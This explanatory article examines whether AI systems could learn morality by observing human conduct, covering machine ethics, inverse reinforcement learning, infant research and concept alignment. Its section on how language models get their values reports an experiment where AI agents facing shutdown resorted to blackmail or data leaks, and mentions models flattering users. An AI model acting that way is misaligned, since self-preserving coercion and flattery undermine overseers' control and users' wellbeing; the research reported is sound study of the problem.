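# Teaching AI Systems Morality by Letting Them Observe Human Conduct

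## The proposal and the case for it

Learning morality by observation is a proposal by some philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers for giving an AI system a sense of right and wrong. Developers would let the system observe how people behave, through cameras and sensors or through recordings and written accounts, and it would work out how to act from those observations instead of from moral rules written into it. Supporters usually compare the system to a child, who learns a good deal about sharing, lying and waiting one's turn before anyone could explain the principles. They add that the system should keep refining its judgement as it gains experience.

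The proposal belongs to machine ethics, a field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. The motive is practical, because a household robot or software assistant will meet situations that its engineers did not anticipate, and some of them matter morally. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) asked whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid even if this delays its work for its owner. They left open whether a machine could ever be a genuine moral agent and focused on how to get one to act as if it were. Moral competence in this sense means reliably recognizing what a situation morally requires and doing it, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones.

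### Conduct, testimony and feedback

A woman finds a wallet on a tram, looks inside for a name, and takes the wallet to the lost property office. A boy going the same way sees all of it. He has observed conduct, meaning what people actually do. If his father tells him that evening that lost things go back to their owners, he receives testimony, which covers everything people say about right and wrong, including instruction, stated rules and verdicts on particular cases. A week later the boy finds a purse and hands it in, and the clerk thanks him. The thanks are feedback, meaning approval, correction or ranking that a learner receives for its own behaviour.

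In ordinary life, testimony, conduct and feedback often come mixed together. The woman may remark that somebody will be looking for the wallet, which gives the boy both an action and a reason for it. The three are still worth distinguishing because they carry different information. Testimony can supply a reason, but a person can praise honesty and keep the wallet. Conduct usually requires a person to give something up and is harder to fake, but it doesn't show the person's reason. The boy cannot tell from the woman's conduct alone whether she was thinking of the owner or of the camera above the door. Feedback applies only to what the learner has already tried.

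The boy on the tram was also only watching. If he found the purse himself, he would have to notice that it mattered, decide what to do while his friends walked on ahead, and perhaps give up money he would like to have. A watcher faces none of these difficulties, but he also does no damage while learning, which is a considerable advantage for a machine. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, say that practical judgement can come from acting in the world and reflecting on how it went, or from observing people of outstanding character. The phrase "learning from experience" covers both, so an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for the other.

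### Three claims

Supporters of the proposal may claim that observing conduct is enough for moral competence, so that a system with a suitable learning method and enough to observe would need no instruction or correction. They may instead claim that observation is necessary, and that no amount of testimony and feedback could replace it. The weakest claim is that observation helps, so that a system does better with it than without it.

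The claims that observation is enough, that it is needed, and that it helps call for different evidence. To refute the claim that it is enough, a critic has to find something that competent people know and that their conduct does not settle. A single learner who became competent through words and correction alone would refute the claim that it is needed. Whether it helps can be measured by comparing learning with and without it. Showing that observation helps therefore does not show that it is enough, and most of the arguments in the literature show only that it helps, even where their conclusions are stronger.

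### Policies, reward functions and language models

An AI system that acts needs a policy, which is a rule, usually learned, for choosing an action in each situation. For example, a policy might include handing in a found wallet that has a name in it. In modern systems, nobody can read the policy as a list because it is spread across a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes those values step by step to improve the outputs.

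A reward function assigns a numerical score to situations or actions, and researchers use it to represent what an agent values. Suppose that returning a lost wallet to its owner scores 10 and each minute of delay subtracts 0.2. The agent will make a twenty-minute detour to return it, which scores 10 − 4 = 6, but not an hour-long one, which scores 10 − 12 = −2. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives such scores and shifts its policy towards the actions that raise the total.

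A demonstration is recorded or witnessed conduct from which a system learns, and the demonstrator is the person whose conduct it is. A system can copy the demonstrator's policy directly by learning to predict and repeat the action he or she took in each situation, which is called behaviour cloning. Or it can infer the reward function that would explain the conduct, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). If the demonstrator has only ever faced twenty-minute detours, a copied policy is not a reliable guide to an hour-long one, whereas an inferred reward function at least yields an answer, though it may be wrong.

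A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each word or fragment that might come next. Developers usually train it further to act as a chat assistant.

### Where the idea comes from

In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that a young person is not a proper hearer of lectures on political wisdom, which for him included questions of noble and just action. Such discussions start from the actions that occur throughout life, and the young lack experience of them. He also thought that anyone who lives by following feelings gets no benefit from knowing how best to live, so age alone was not the obstacle. Supporters of machine learning readily quote Aristotle on the need for experience, but the passage supports them less than they might wish. The experience he meant comes from taking part in life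 (elsewhere he traces good character to habit), and here it prepares a listener for argument, so the passage supports combining experience with testimony.

Alan Turing brought the comparison with a child into computing in 1950, when he suggested that researchers program a child's mind and educate it instead of trying to program an adult's. He guessed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. He planned to teach the machine mostly through instruction and feedback. But if a teacher can only reward and punish, he noted, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem this way would have to guess each word and be hit for every mistake. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. His plan gave no particular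 role to observing people, and it was not about moral education.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who helped establish machine ethics as a field, supplied the vocabulary that most later writers use. A top-down approach tries to program a stated moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's categorical imperative. A bottom-up approach sets up conditions in which acceptable behaviour can develop through learning or simulated evolution. The magazine Yale Scientific likened this to the way children learn right from wrong through social context and experience, and reported Wallach's complaint that top-down principles can be too abstract to apply to a specific case. Wallach (2007) also remarked that researchers had hardly applied machine learning to moral development, and wondered how anyone would specify the goal of an evolutionary system meant to favour the survival of the "most moral". The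 same problem affects every learning method, because each needs a measure of success and people disagree about what that measure should be in ethics. In *Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* (2009), a chapter of their book *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen turned to Aristotelian virtues as a hybrid of the two approaches.

Neither term refers specifically to observing people. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) came closer in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They doubted that anyone could write human preferences down explicitly for a system that acts across many domains. Nobody can yet turn a whole body of law, their example, into a numerical function, and a literal version would work poorly anyway, because legislators assume that people with background values will interpret the text flexibly and case by case. They suggested two relevant alternatives. A system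 could infer the preferences of a "rational or nearly rational" actor by observing its behaviour, which is IRL. Or researchers could take direct inspiration from how humans acquire ethical values, an option the paper covers in half a sentence.

Berberich and Diepold proposed building a machine with a built-in capacity to form character traits, then placing it where it could learn good ones. It would learn partly from exemplars, demonstrators whom people choose because they consider them morally admirable. The machine would use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to estimate an exemplar's reward function, then train its own policy on that estimate. Their boldest claim was that imitating exemplars can solve the value alignment problem, the problem of making a machine's goals match what humans value. But in their design, feedback from other people and reflection on its own past actions would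 also shape the machine's values. They argued for this design but ran no experiment.

Berberich and Diepold suggested recording many ordinary people as they respond to a set of test situations, because Plutarch's Lives and the stories of saints contain too few cases, and the situations in them differ too much from modern ones. They expected people to behave better than usual because they would know they were being recorded. That may well be true, but people who act for a record are partly stating how one ought to behave, and to that extent the machine would be learning from testimony after all.

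### Four arguments in its favour

The philosophical case rests mainly on the suspicion that nobody can write moral knowledge down in full. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argued that no reasonably adult moral outlook can be reduced to a code. However subtle the rules, cases will arise where applying them mechanically seems wrong even to their author. For example, a rule to spare people's feelings fails when someone else's right is at stake and should take priority. A kind person must be able to recognize such cases, so a complete rule for kindness would need to include fairness and, by the same reasoning, every other virtue.

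McDowell used an example from Wittgenstein to discuss how people learn such a thing. A pupil who has been adding 2 without a mistake reaches 1000 and goes on with 1004, 1008. The earlier answers didn't rule this out, since any finite stretch of behaviour fits more than one continuation. On McDowell's account, people go on in the same way because they share a human nature and a way of living, which makes the same cases strike them as similar, and not because they follow an inner rulebook. Given that background, a little teaching is enough. Someone tells or shows the pupil what to do in a few cases, with some talk about why, and the pupil goes on to new cases unaided.

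This argument supports learning from cases, but not from conduct alone, because McDowell's pupil also hears what people say. The teaching succeeds because the pupil is human. A system without that shared background could take in the same cases and extend them wrongly, like the pupil who adds two to 1000 and writes 1004. Some philosophers also reject the premise that morality cannot be codified. If a moral principle supplies only one reason among several, and other reasons can outweigh it, perhaps a code is possible after all. The separate objection that a computer program is itself a code, and so could never hold uncodifiable knowledge, is weaker than it looks. Turing distinguished precepts that a person can consciously follow from laws that describe how a body behaves. A neural network obeys such laws without containing a list of precepts.

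Conduct also shows how people make trade-offs, which stated principles mostly leave out. Nearly everyone approves of loyalty to friends and of keeping promises, but that agreement doesn't settle what to do when the two conflict. Russell and colleagues ask how a self-driving car should weigh a small probability of injuring someone against the near-certainty of a large material cost. Drivers answer questions like this every day without stating a principle. McDowell gives the example of a person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. An observer learns which concern took priority on that occasion, and according to McDowell, no ranking drawn up in advance could have settled every such case.

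This argument is more specific to conduct than the others for the proposal, and it makes a good case that observation helps. But reading the trade-off correctly is harder. As McDowell pointed out, the person might have gone to the friend because it was the thing to do, or despite thinking that it was not, and the action would look the same. His account of courage raises another problem. In his view, when a brave person holds her ground, the danger in that situation gives her no reason at all to leave, rather than a weak reason that she has weighed against others. An observer who fits numerical weights to her choice will conclude that she places little value on her life, and will wrongly predict that she will stay in a situation where she rightly runs.

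Cultural differences give a third reason to let a system observe people before it acts. A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow, and many norms are local: when to take off one's shoes, how long to bargain, whether to correct an older colleague in public. Aristotle remarked that noble and just actions vary so much that they seem to exist only by convention. Allen and colleagues argue that engineers have no clear task specification for moral behaviour because people disagree about it. Berberich and Diepold add that manners learned in one culture may fail in another, and they would let each cultural region choose its own exemplars democratically. However, a developer could write a separate rulebook for each country, so these differences favour observation only where the local rules are unwritten or the written ones do not match what people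 do. Observation also does not settle whether a given local norm deserves to be followed.

Norms also change. Etiquette about filming strangers or answering messages at dinner hardly existed a generation ago, and a list of rules built into a system at that time would not cover it. A system that keeps observing can learn new norms without waiting for anyone to revise the list. But it would also adopt changes for the worse, and it would be late to adopt changes for the better. In a town where most households kept slaves, the few people who refused would have looked like noise in the data, and a learner that tracked the majority would have learned to keep slaves. The argument therefore shows only that observation helps a system know what people currently do and expect, which is less than supporters of the proposal need.

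### How present language models get their values

Developers of language models combine observation with nearly all of its alternatives. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing that includes novels, news reports, biographies, court judgments and arguments between strangers on the internet. Later stages train it towards particular values. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic write detailed documents, known as model specs or constitutions, that define how a model should behave, and then typically fine-tune the model on examples of the desired behaviour. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of data. Developers also commonly use feedback, in which people or other models compare several answers to the same question,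 and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

In one respect, a language model has been exposed to far more human behaviour than any child, but through writing. People write about events they find worth describing, such as the return or theft of a wallet, while most everyday conduct goes unrecorded. These accounts also tend to include a judgement, in the narrator's tone or the headline's wording, so conduct and testimony are hard to separate in the text. The example answers used in fine-tuning demonstrate what an assistant ought to say, which is closer to a stated ideal than to anybody's ordinary behaviour, and the specification is plain testimony. A well-behaved language model therefore doesn't prove that observing conduct is enough, because it has also been instructed and corrected.

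One experiment begins to separate the effect of examples from the effect of explanations. The Decoder reports that a team led by Chloe Li in the Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the AI company Anthropic, started with two identical models. They trained one on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. They then fine-tuned both on the same statements of those preferences. Afterwards, the first model favoured pro-American policy positions, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. The examples were identical, so the difference came from the explanations, which is evidence against the view that demonstrations are enough.

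The team then tested the method in scenarios where an AI agent discovers that it is about to be shut down, and counted how often the agent resorted to harmful actions such as blackmail or leaking data. Adding the stage of explanatory documents cut the average rate from 54 to 7 percent for the model Qwen3-32B and from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. A rival method from OpenAI brought the rates to 14 and 48 percent, respectively. However, the researchers examined only one kind of misbehaviour and did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. The examples were also samples of desired model behaviour, so the experiment did not test whether a model can learn from observing people.

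Models given specifications that explained the values behind the rules handled new cases better than models given only the rules. Models with only the rules tended to reinterpret them to excuse harm, for instance by treating their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule forbade. McDowell argued that applying a code mechanically goes wrong sooner or later, and here the errors favoured the agent. The team also found that concrete guidance worked better than general principles, such as telling the model to behave like an ethical human. That instruction should have worked better if pre-training on the written record of human conduct had already settled what an ethical human does.

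## What a child brings to moral learning, and whether an AI has it

Learning takes both input and a mind that can use it, as Nichols (2026) argues in *Moral Learning*. A camera on a tram can record a passenger's conduct as fully as a child sees it, but the camera learns nothing from it. Nichols uses the term "starting states" for what a learner already notices, how it reacts and what it can represent. Some of these may be innate, and babies may learn others in their first months. Psychologists have reported several that matter for morality, although the evidence for some is weaker than popular accounts suggest.

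### Responding to distress

In 1971 the psychologist Marvin Simner played newborns recordings of another newborn crying, a five-month-old crying, a computer-made cry, and white noise at the same volume. They cried notably more at the newborn's cry than at the other sounds, and independent groups later got the same result. In 1981 Hay, Nash and Pederson watched how six-month-olds reacted when another baby began to fuss. The babies rarely became upset themselves. They tended to focus on the other baby, often leaning over, gesturing or touching, with a sober or concerned look.

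A baby might also react to crying simply because it is an unpleasant noise. Ruffman and colleagues, in *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, compared two-year-olds' reactions to crying and to white noise with similar acoustics, and found little difference. Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025), in *Contagious Crying Revisited*, then tested 313 infants aged 10 to 11 months in Uganda and the United Kingdom, comparing crying with a siren edited to rise and fall like a cry. A thermal camera tracked the temperature at the tip of each infant's nose, which changes with emotional arousal. Crying changed this temperature more than the siren did and drew stronger visible reactions. Dislike of the noise therefore cannot fully explain infants' reactions at that age, though it might explain newborns'.

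Even a real sensitivity to others' distress may have little effect on how a child behaves. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports that toddlers under three, observed among their classmates, were mostly indifferent when another child cried. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, add that by their first birthday infants are increasingly likely both to help other people and to hit them. A child probably starts with some response to distress, but it is patchy and needs a good deal of upbringing.

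### Reading goals from behaviour

An observer who saw only movements would copy a person's mistakes along with everything else. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff devised a way to test whether children see more than movements, and *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* describes one version. An adult tries three times to drop a string of beads into a cup, misses each time, and hands the beads to the child. A child who understands what the adult was trying to do puts the beads in the cup, even though nobody has demonstrated it.

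*The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* includes two related tasks. In the first, an adult flaps the top of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!" The child passes by pressing the button and leaving the top alone. In the second, the adult shows disgust at the food the child prefers, such as crackers, and enjoyment of another, such as broccoli. She then holds out a hand for some food. A child who gives her the broccoli has understood that other people may want something different. In earlier studies, children passed the box task at about 12 months and the food task at about 18 months.

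Stronger claims about infants have held up less well. In 2002 Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported that 14-month-olds copied an odd action only when the adult had freely chosen it, and concluded that infants judge whether an action is rational. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, changed how eye-catching the surrounding objects were and got the opposite pattern, which suggests distraction produced the original result. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated a well-known test of whether toddlers understand false beliefs. Only about half of the 160 two-year-olds even looked to the place where the person was about to act. So a one-year-old can probably tell what somebody is trying to do in simple cases, but it is much less certain that the child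 understands why.

### Choosing whom to copy and which rules to accept

Children are selective about whom they copy. Fourteen-month-olds imitate an adult who has proved reliable more readily than one who has not, according to *The Peer Model Advantage in Infants' Imitation of Familiar Gestures*. They also favour people who speak their own language, though shared language is a poorer guide to good conduct than reliability. In *Do Children Copy an Expert or a Majority?*, 24 of 44 children copied the competent demonstrator in both trials, and only 4 copied the incompetent one in both. This preference appeared in practical tasks and in tasks about how something is supposed to be done.

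Children are also selective about whose testimony they trust. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the standard experiment, in which one adult names familiar objects correctly and another names them incorrectly. Preschool children then prefer to take new information from the accurate adult. By age five, they also prefer informative speakers to people who utter only tautologies, according to *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*.

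A person who names objects correctly may still be a poor moral example. A much-cited line of experiments seemed to show that infants can also judge who is a good one. Infants watched one character help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and then preferred the helper. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories and ran a comparison version without the social element. Of the infants who saw the helping and hindering, 49.34 percent preferred the helper, about what chance would produce.

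Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, point out that pooled estimates still show a preference for helpers when the failed replications are included. In their own online experiment, 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that always returned a ball than at one that always took it away. But when each puppet's first act was out of character and its next four were consistent, the infants showed no preference. Real demonstrators are often inconsistent, so this early ability, if it exists, would be of limited use to a learner.

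The evidence that slightly older children question rules is firmer. Dahl and Srinivasan report that three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it and adults had given permission. When asked why, they say that hitting hurts. A learner that only copied what adults do and allow would have no basis for disagreeing with them. But these children have had three years of testimony and feedback, including strong reactions from their families whenever they hit someone, so the finding does not show that they learned this by watching.

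### Railton's argument from prediction

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, makes the most developed case that a machine could learn morality roughly as children do. He begins with how infants learn language. They hear a great deal of speech, form expectations about what comes next, and adjust when they are wrong. Because speech has structure, a learner that represents this structure compactly will predict better than one that memorizes sounds. Machine learning systems had already begun to learn grammar this way, without having it programmed in.

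He then applies the same reasoning to people. The people who look after an infant matter more to her than anything else in her surroundings. To predict what they will do, she must represent their goals and beliefs as distinct from her own. She must also learn to tell an accident from a deliberate act, because somebody who shoves her on purpose may well do it again. Moral judgement needs the same information about who is harmed, whether anybody meant it and who can be trusted. Anything that learns to predict human behaviour well enough would therefore acquire much of what it needs for moral judgement.

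In Railton's account, the learner needs to start with curiosity and default trust. Curiosity makes failed expectations uncomfortable enough to investigate. Default trust is a readiness to rely on one's own senses and on other people until experience gives a reason to stop. An infant can't first prove that her eyes are reliable, because the proof would have to come through her eyes. With other people, default trust extends to cooperation. By their second year, infants spontaneously try to help an adult, even a stranger, finish a failed task, with no promise of a reward.

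The list does not include human feelings. A translation program can choose "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" over a flatter English version without feeling nostalgic, and corporations make and keep agreements although they have no emotions. Railton suggests that machines could learn by watching people for countless hours, predicting first the next instant and then the next minute, and by taking part in shared tasks as apprentices.

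### Moral nativism

Moral nativists hold that children have an innate faculty dedicated to morality. *Learning Moral Rules* (2018) explains that the most prominent contemporary defenders of this view rely on a "linguistic analogy" with Noam Chomsky's theory of language. Chomsky argued that children end up knowing more grammar than the speech around them could have taught them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* sets out the conclusion that children must therefore have a learning system specific to language. The moral version of the argument starts from the fact that small children draw distinctions that few adults ever explain to them, such as the one between a harmful act and a merely forbidden one.

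Nativists who argue that children see too little to learn morality from experience have to say what evidence is missing. This is difficult, because families react very differently to a bitten sibling and to a spilled drink, and children see thousands of such reactions. Railton adds that even an infant with an innate grammar would have to separate speech from other noise, so she would need powerful general learning anyway. Everyone in this dispute accepts some innate starting states, but they disagree about whether any of these are specific to morality.

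Trolley problems look like good evidence for a dedicated moral faculty, because people answer them quickly and confidently but struggle to explain their answers, much as a native speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing the rule. About 80 percent of Railton's students would divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it kills one. About 75 percent would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Some psychologists attribute the difference to a gut reaction against using physical force. Railton therefore asked about beckoning to a man across the track so that he steps into the trolley's path and stops it. Although nobody touches the man, 60 to 70 percent said one should not do it. But 70 to 90 percent approved of waving the five workers off the track, even when the wave also lured another man onto it.

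Railton then asked how students would feel about a roommate who had done these things. Most would trust the roommate less after the push or the beckoning, while the wave and the diverted trolley mostly made no difference. He infers that people judge such an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it, using a model of people built from experience. He calls these classroom polls only suggestive. The results are evidence against the physical-force explanation, but a nativist could accept them and reply that the ability to judge character is innate.

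This dispute matters less for AI than it may seem. Language models write grammatical sentences without a built-in grammar, though they have read far more text than any child hears. This shows that grammar can be learned from data, but children may still learn it another way. Similarly, even if moral nativism is true of children, a machine might be able to learn the same moral distinctions from much more material than a child receives.

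### The objection that an AI is not a child

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, reject the comparison between raising a child and training an AI in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* They say children are not blank slates. The Soviet Union tried to produce a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man and failed because human nature persisted. A child's response to a given upbringing depends on the human brain, so a machine with a different architecture and origin would respond differently to the same kindergarten. They attribute human empathy to a lucky accident that AI development is unlikely to repeat.

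Their point about responses is their best. Suppose the boy on the tram had kept the purse and his father asked how he would feel if somebody kept his. The question works because the boy can imagine the loss and dislikes it. A system with nothing to lose would learn only that fathers ask this question. The objection also counts against Turing's guess that a child's brain is like a new notebook. It is weaker against Railton, who specifies what the learner must start with, although he has to explain how engineers would build default trust and cooperativeness into a machine.

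The Soviet example is less helpful to Yudkowsky and Soares, because it shows that evolved drives resist an upbringing that goes against them, and a neural network has no evolved drives. In the cheese experiment, changing the explanation given during training was enough to shift a model's views on politics or its taste in art. Such a system seems easier to shape than a child, and the danger is that trainers will shape it into something they did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares note that ChatGPT seemed to lead mentally unwell users deeper into psychosis, which they take as a sign of values unlike ours. The behaviour may also have a more ordinary cause, since a system trained on approval can learn to flatter, just as a child can.

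Their second objection is that imitating a trait is not the same as having it. An AI that imitates a drunk person, for example, does not become drunk. That is true because drunkenness is a state of the body. Moral competence is a matter of performance, which makes it more like chess, where anyone who could imitate a grandmaster's moves well enough in every position would be playing grandmaster chess. But the imitation has to hold in positions that nobody has played before, and whether it does depends on what produces the moves.

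### What current models show

Research on language models has partly tested Railton's analogy since he wrote. Much of it uses moral foundations theory, Jonathan Haidt's proposal that moral judgements rest on a handful of concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers could read these categories off a model's internal activity with a simple linear calculation, although nobody had explicitly trained the model on morality. Railton would expect roughly this, but the training text is full of moral verdicts, so the model may have learned the categories from testimony rather than from descriptions of conduct. The review also reports that models apply their stated principles inconsistently to concrete cases and adapt their justifications to who seems to be asking.

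It is unclear whether better prediction brings a model's values closer to ours. Earlier work in the same review found that larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. But Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared a wide range of models with a nationally representative sample of people and found that more capable models differed more from the people. Later training may explain this, since a model could accurately predict what most people would say and still have learned to answer differently.

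In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic moral dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, which are no longer the newest. Another model graded more than 600 answers on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment at stage 1, through following rules at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 percent of the answers, compared with roughly 20 percent for people. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. Some models also gave higher-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. The researchers suspect that models have learned what mature moral reasoning sounds like without developing it, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

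Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person can usually defend either choice in a dilemma at any stage, so a choice by itself probably has no stage. There is also little reason to expect a system trained largely on adult writing to pass through the stages of childhood. The sameness of the models' answers is more troubling, because people shift between stages depending on the problem. However, scores so near the top of the scale have little room to vary. *EMNLP* (2025) tested models in the role of teachers and did find variation. Models consistently scored lower on dilemmas that called for subtle emotional reasoning, and many did better in Chinese than in English.

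These tests measure what models say about dilemmas, which is quite different from what infants do. A current assistant will usually respond to news of a death with sympathy, say what a character in a story is trying to do, and refuse some instructions because they would cause harm. These behaviours resemble three of the child's capacities. But the character's goal is often stated in the text, and developers have trained the assistant to sympathize and refuse, so its sympathy and refusals are little evidence of the independence that a four-year-old shows.

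AI systems are least like children in choosing whom to copy. A child who notices that an adult is unreliable tends to stop copying her. Pre-training, however, rewards a model as much for predicting a crank as for predicting a careful historian. The model may well learn to tell them apart, because that helps it predict both, but unless developers filter the text, nothing at that stage favours the historian.

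### Whether caring has to come first

Nichols describes a 1964 experiment in which monkeys learned to pull a chain for food. The experimenters then altered the apparatus so that pulling the chain also shocked a monkey in a nearby cage, which shrieked. Most of the monkeys chose to go hungry because they already found the shriek hard to bear. A system that only predicts would learn the connection between chain and shriek just as well, but it could go on pulling.

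Dahl and Srinivasan hold that morality requires a capacity to care about other people as well as to understand them, and that prediction provides only the understanding. Railton partly acknowledges this gap, saying that a machine can do without human empathy if it models other people's inner states well and gives their goals weight for their own sake. But swindlers are often excellent at modeling other people's inner states without caring about their goals. Railton replies that psychopaths tend to be poor at attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, so moral and general intelligence may have a common basis. He also argues that opportunists can exploit a community that shares knowledge but cannot build one. The first reply rests on a pattern in human brains that may not carry over to machines. The second explains why a society needs cooperative members but doesn't give any particular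 system a reason to cooperate.

A system could learn by observation what hurts people, what they expect and whom they trust without first caring about them. If it copied the behaviour of kind people, it would even act kindly as long as its situations resembled theirs. But it will not use its knowledge for other people's sake in a new situation unless something makes their interests count, and watching them more closely will not do that. Developers of language models try to do this afterwards, through fine-tuning and feedback.

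Concern for others that is added late cannot guide the learning that came before it. A baby who leans towards a crying playmate gets a better view of what is wrong and what helps, so her concern directs her attention while she is still learning. A language model in pre-training, by contrast, does not choose what it reads.

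## Recognising what a person is doing

A man walks up to a park bench, picks up a grey bag and leaves with it. If the bag belongs to a stranger and he plans to keep it, he is stealing. If his mother left it there and asked him to fetch it, he is helping her. If he owns an identical bag and thinks this one is his, he is making a mistake. A camera would record the same few seconds in all three cases. Even a one-year-old could probably tell that he wants the bag, but he wants it in every case, so recognising his immediate goal isn't enough to tell what kind of act it is.

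An observer has to supply the rest, including what the man intends to do with the bag, whose bag he believes it is, what his relationship to the owner is, and whether she consented. His alternatives matter too, because taking a stranger's bag home looks worse if there is a lost property office across the road. The consequences also matter, and they are serious if the bag contains somebody's insulin.

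An observer who watches for longer can see some of this. The man may stop at the gate, look inside the bag and hurry back. Somebody who was there ten minutes earlier would know who put the bag down. But long observation requires a good memory, which current systems may lack. *EgoMonth* (2026) tests models on first-person video collected over about a month, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did far worse than humans on several tasks. Even long observation may not reveal the man's intention, since a thief and a helper can both carry the bag straight home.

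### Concept alignment

People act on their own understanding of a situation, which may differ from an observer's. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes that she knows about the bike lane may conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. The researchers use "construal" to mean the simplified picture of a situation that a person plans with. They argue that a machine has to work out people's construals to infer their values, and call this matching of concepts "concept alignment".

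Standard IRL treats the inference as a problem in probability. The observer sees a path ζ, meaning a sequence of situations and actions, and calculates how probable each candidate reward function R is:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

To get P(ζ | R), the observer assumes that the person planned with an accurate picture, T, of how the world responds to each action. Rane and colleagues replace T with the person's own picture, T̃, and infer it together with the reward function:

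P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

In their example, Alice wants a cup of coffee. She much prefers a family bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

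For example, suppose Alice makes three trips. On the first, she can reach the bakery by an open street, and she goes there. On the other two, she could reach it only by cutting through the building, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose people choose their favourite 90 percent of the time when they think they can reach both places, and always go to the restaurant when they think the bakery is closed off. If Alice knows about the building, the probability of these three trips is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers the restaurant. The standard observer therefore considers the restaurant nine times as likely to be her favourite. An observer who allows that she may not know about the building considers two more possibilities, under which the probability of the trips is 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1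 if she prefers the restaurant. If all four possibilities were equally likely at the start, this observer puts the probability that she prefers the bakery at about 83 percent.

More data of the same kind would make the standard observer more confident in the wrong answer. After thirty trips in the same proportions, its odds in favour of the restaurant are 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) to 1. Rane and colleagues do not state a result about unlimited data, but the arithmetic shows why it would not help. The second observer does better with more trips, as long as the street is open on some of them. If it saw Alice only on days when the street was closed, it would end up close to fifty-fifty, however long it watched.

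The researchers ran the comparison in three simulated mazes, with easily missed gaps in place of the unlocked buildings. A simulated person who overlooked the gaps reached the preferred goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard method confidently picked the wrong goal as the favourite, while the joint method picked the right one. When the person knew about the gaps, the two methods performed equally well.

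Rane and colleagues also apply a formula that Luca Viano and others published in 2021, which sets an upper limit on how much worse a learner can do by ignoring construals. The limit is γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × d, where Rmax is the size of the largest reward, γ is the discount rate (how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later), and d measures the largest mismatch between the real world and the person's picture of it. If a person thinks an open door is locked, d is 2, its highest possible value. With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 10, the limit is 1,800. But total discounted reward in such a task can only range from −100 to 100, so the gap can't exceed 200. The formula allows for a large error but doesn't show that one will occur, so the mazes are better evidence.

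People seem to do this kind of reasoning naturally. The researchers showed 100 participants the same paths and asked what each walker preferred and whether they had noticed the gaps. In the hard case, 70 percent identified the right goal, and in the other three cases 98 or 99 percent did. But the instructions had told participants that some walkers might overlook the gaps, and the joint method was also built to consider that possibility, whereas an observer of real life has to think of it first. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings contain countless more features and that their hard-coded model would not be enough for them.

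An observer can also misread people because it lacks a concept they are using. A system with no concept of saving a seat would see the bag on the bench as abandoned and misread everyone who walked around it. Adding T̃ to the calculation doesn't help if none of the candidate pictures includes saved seats.

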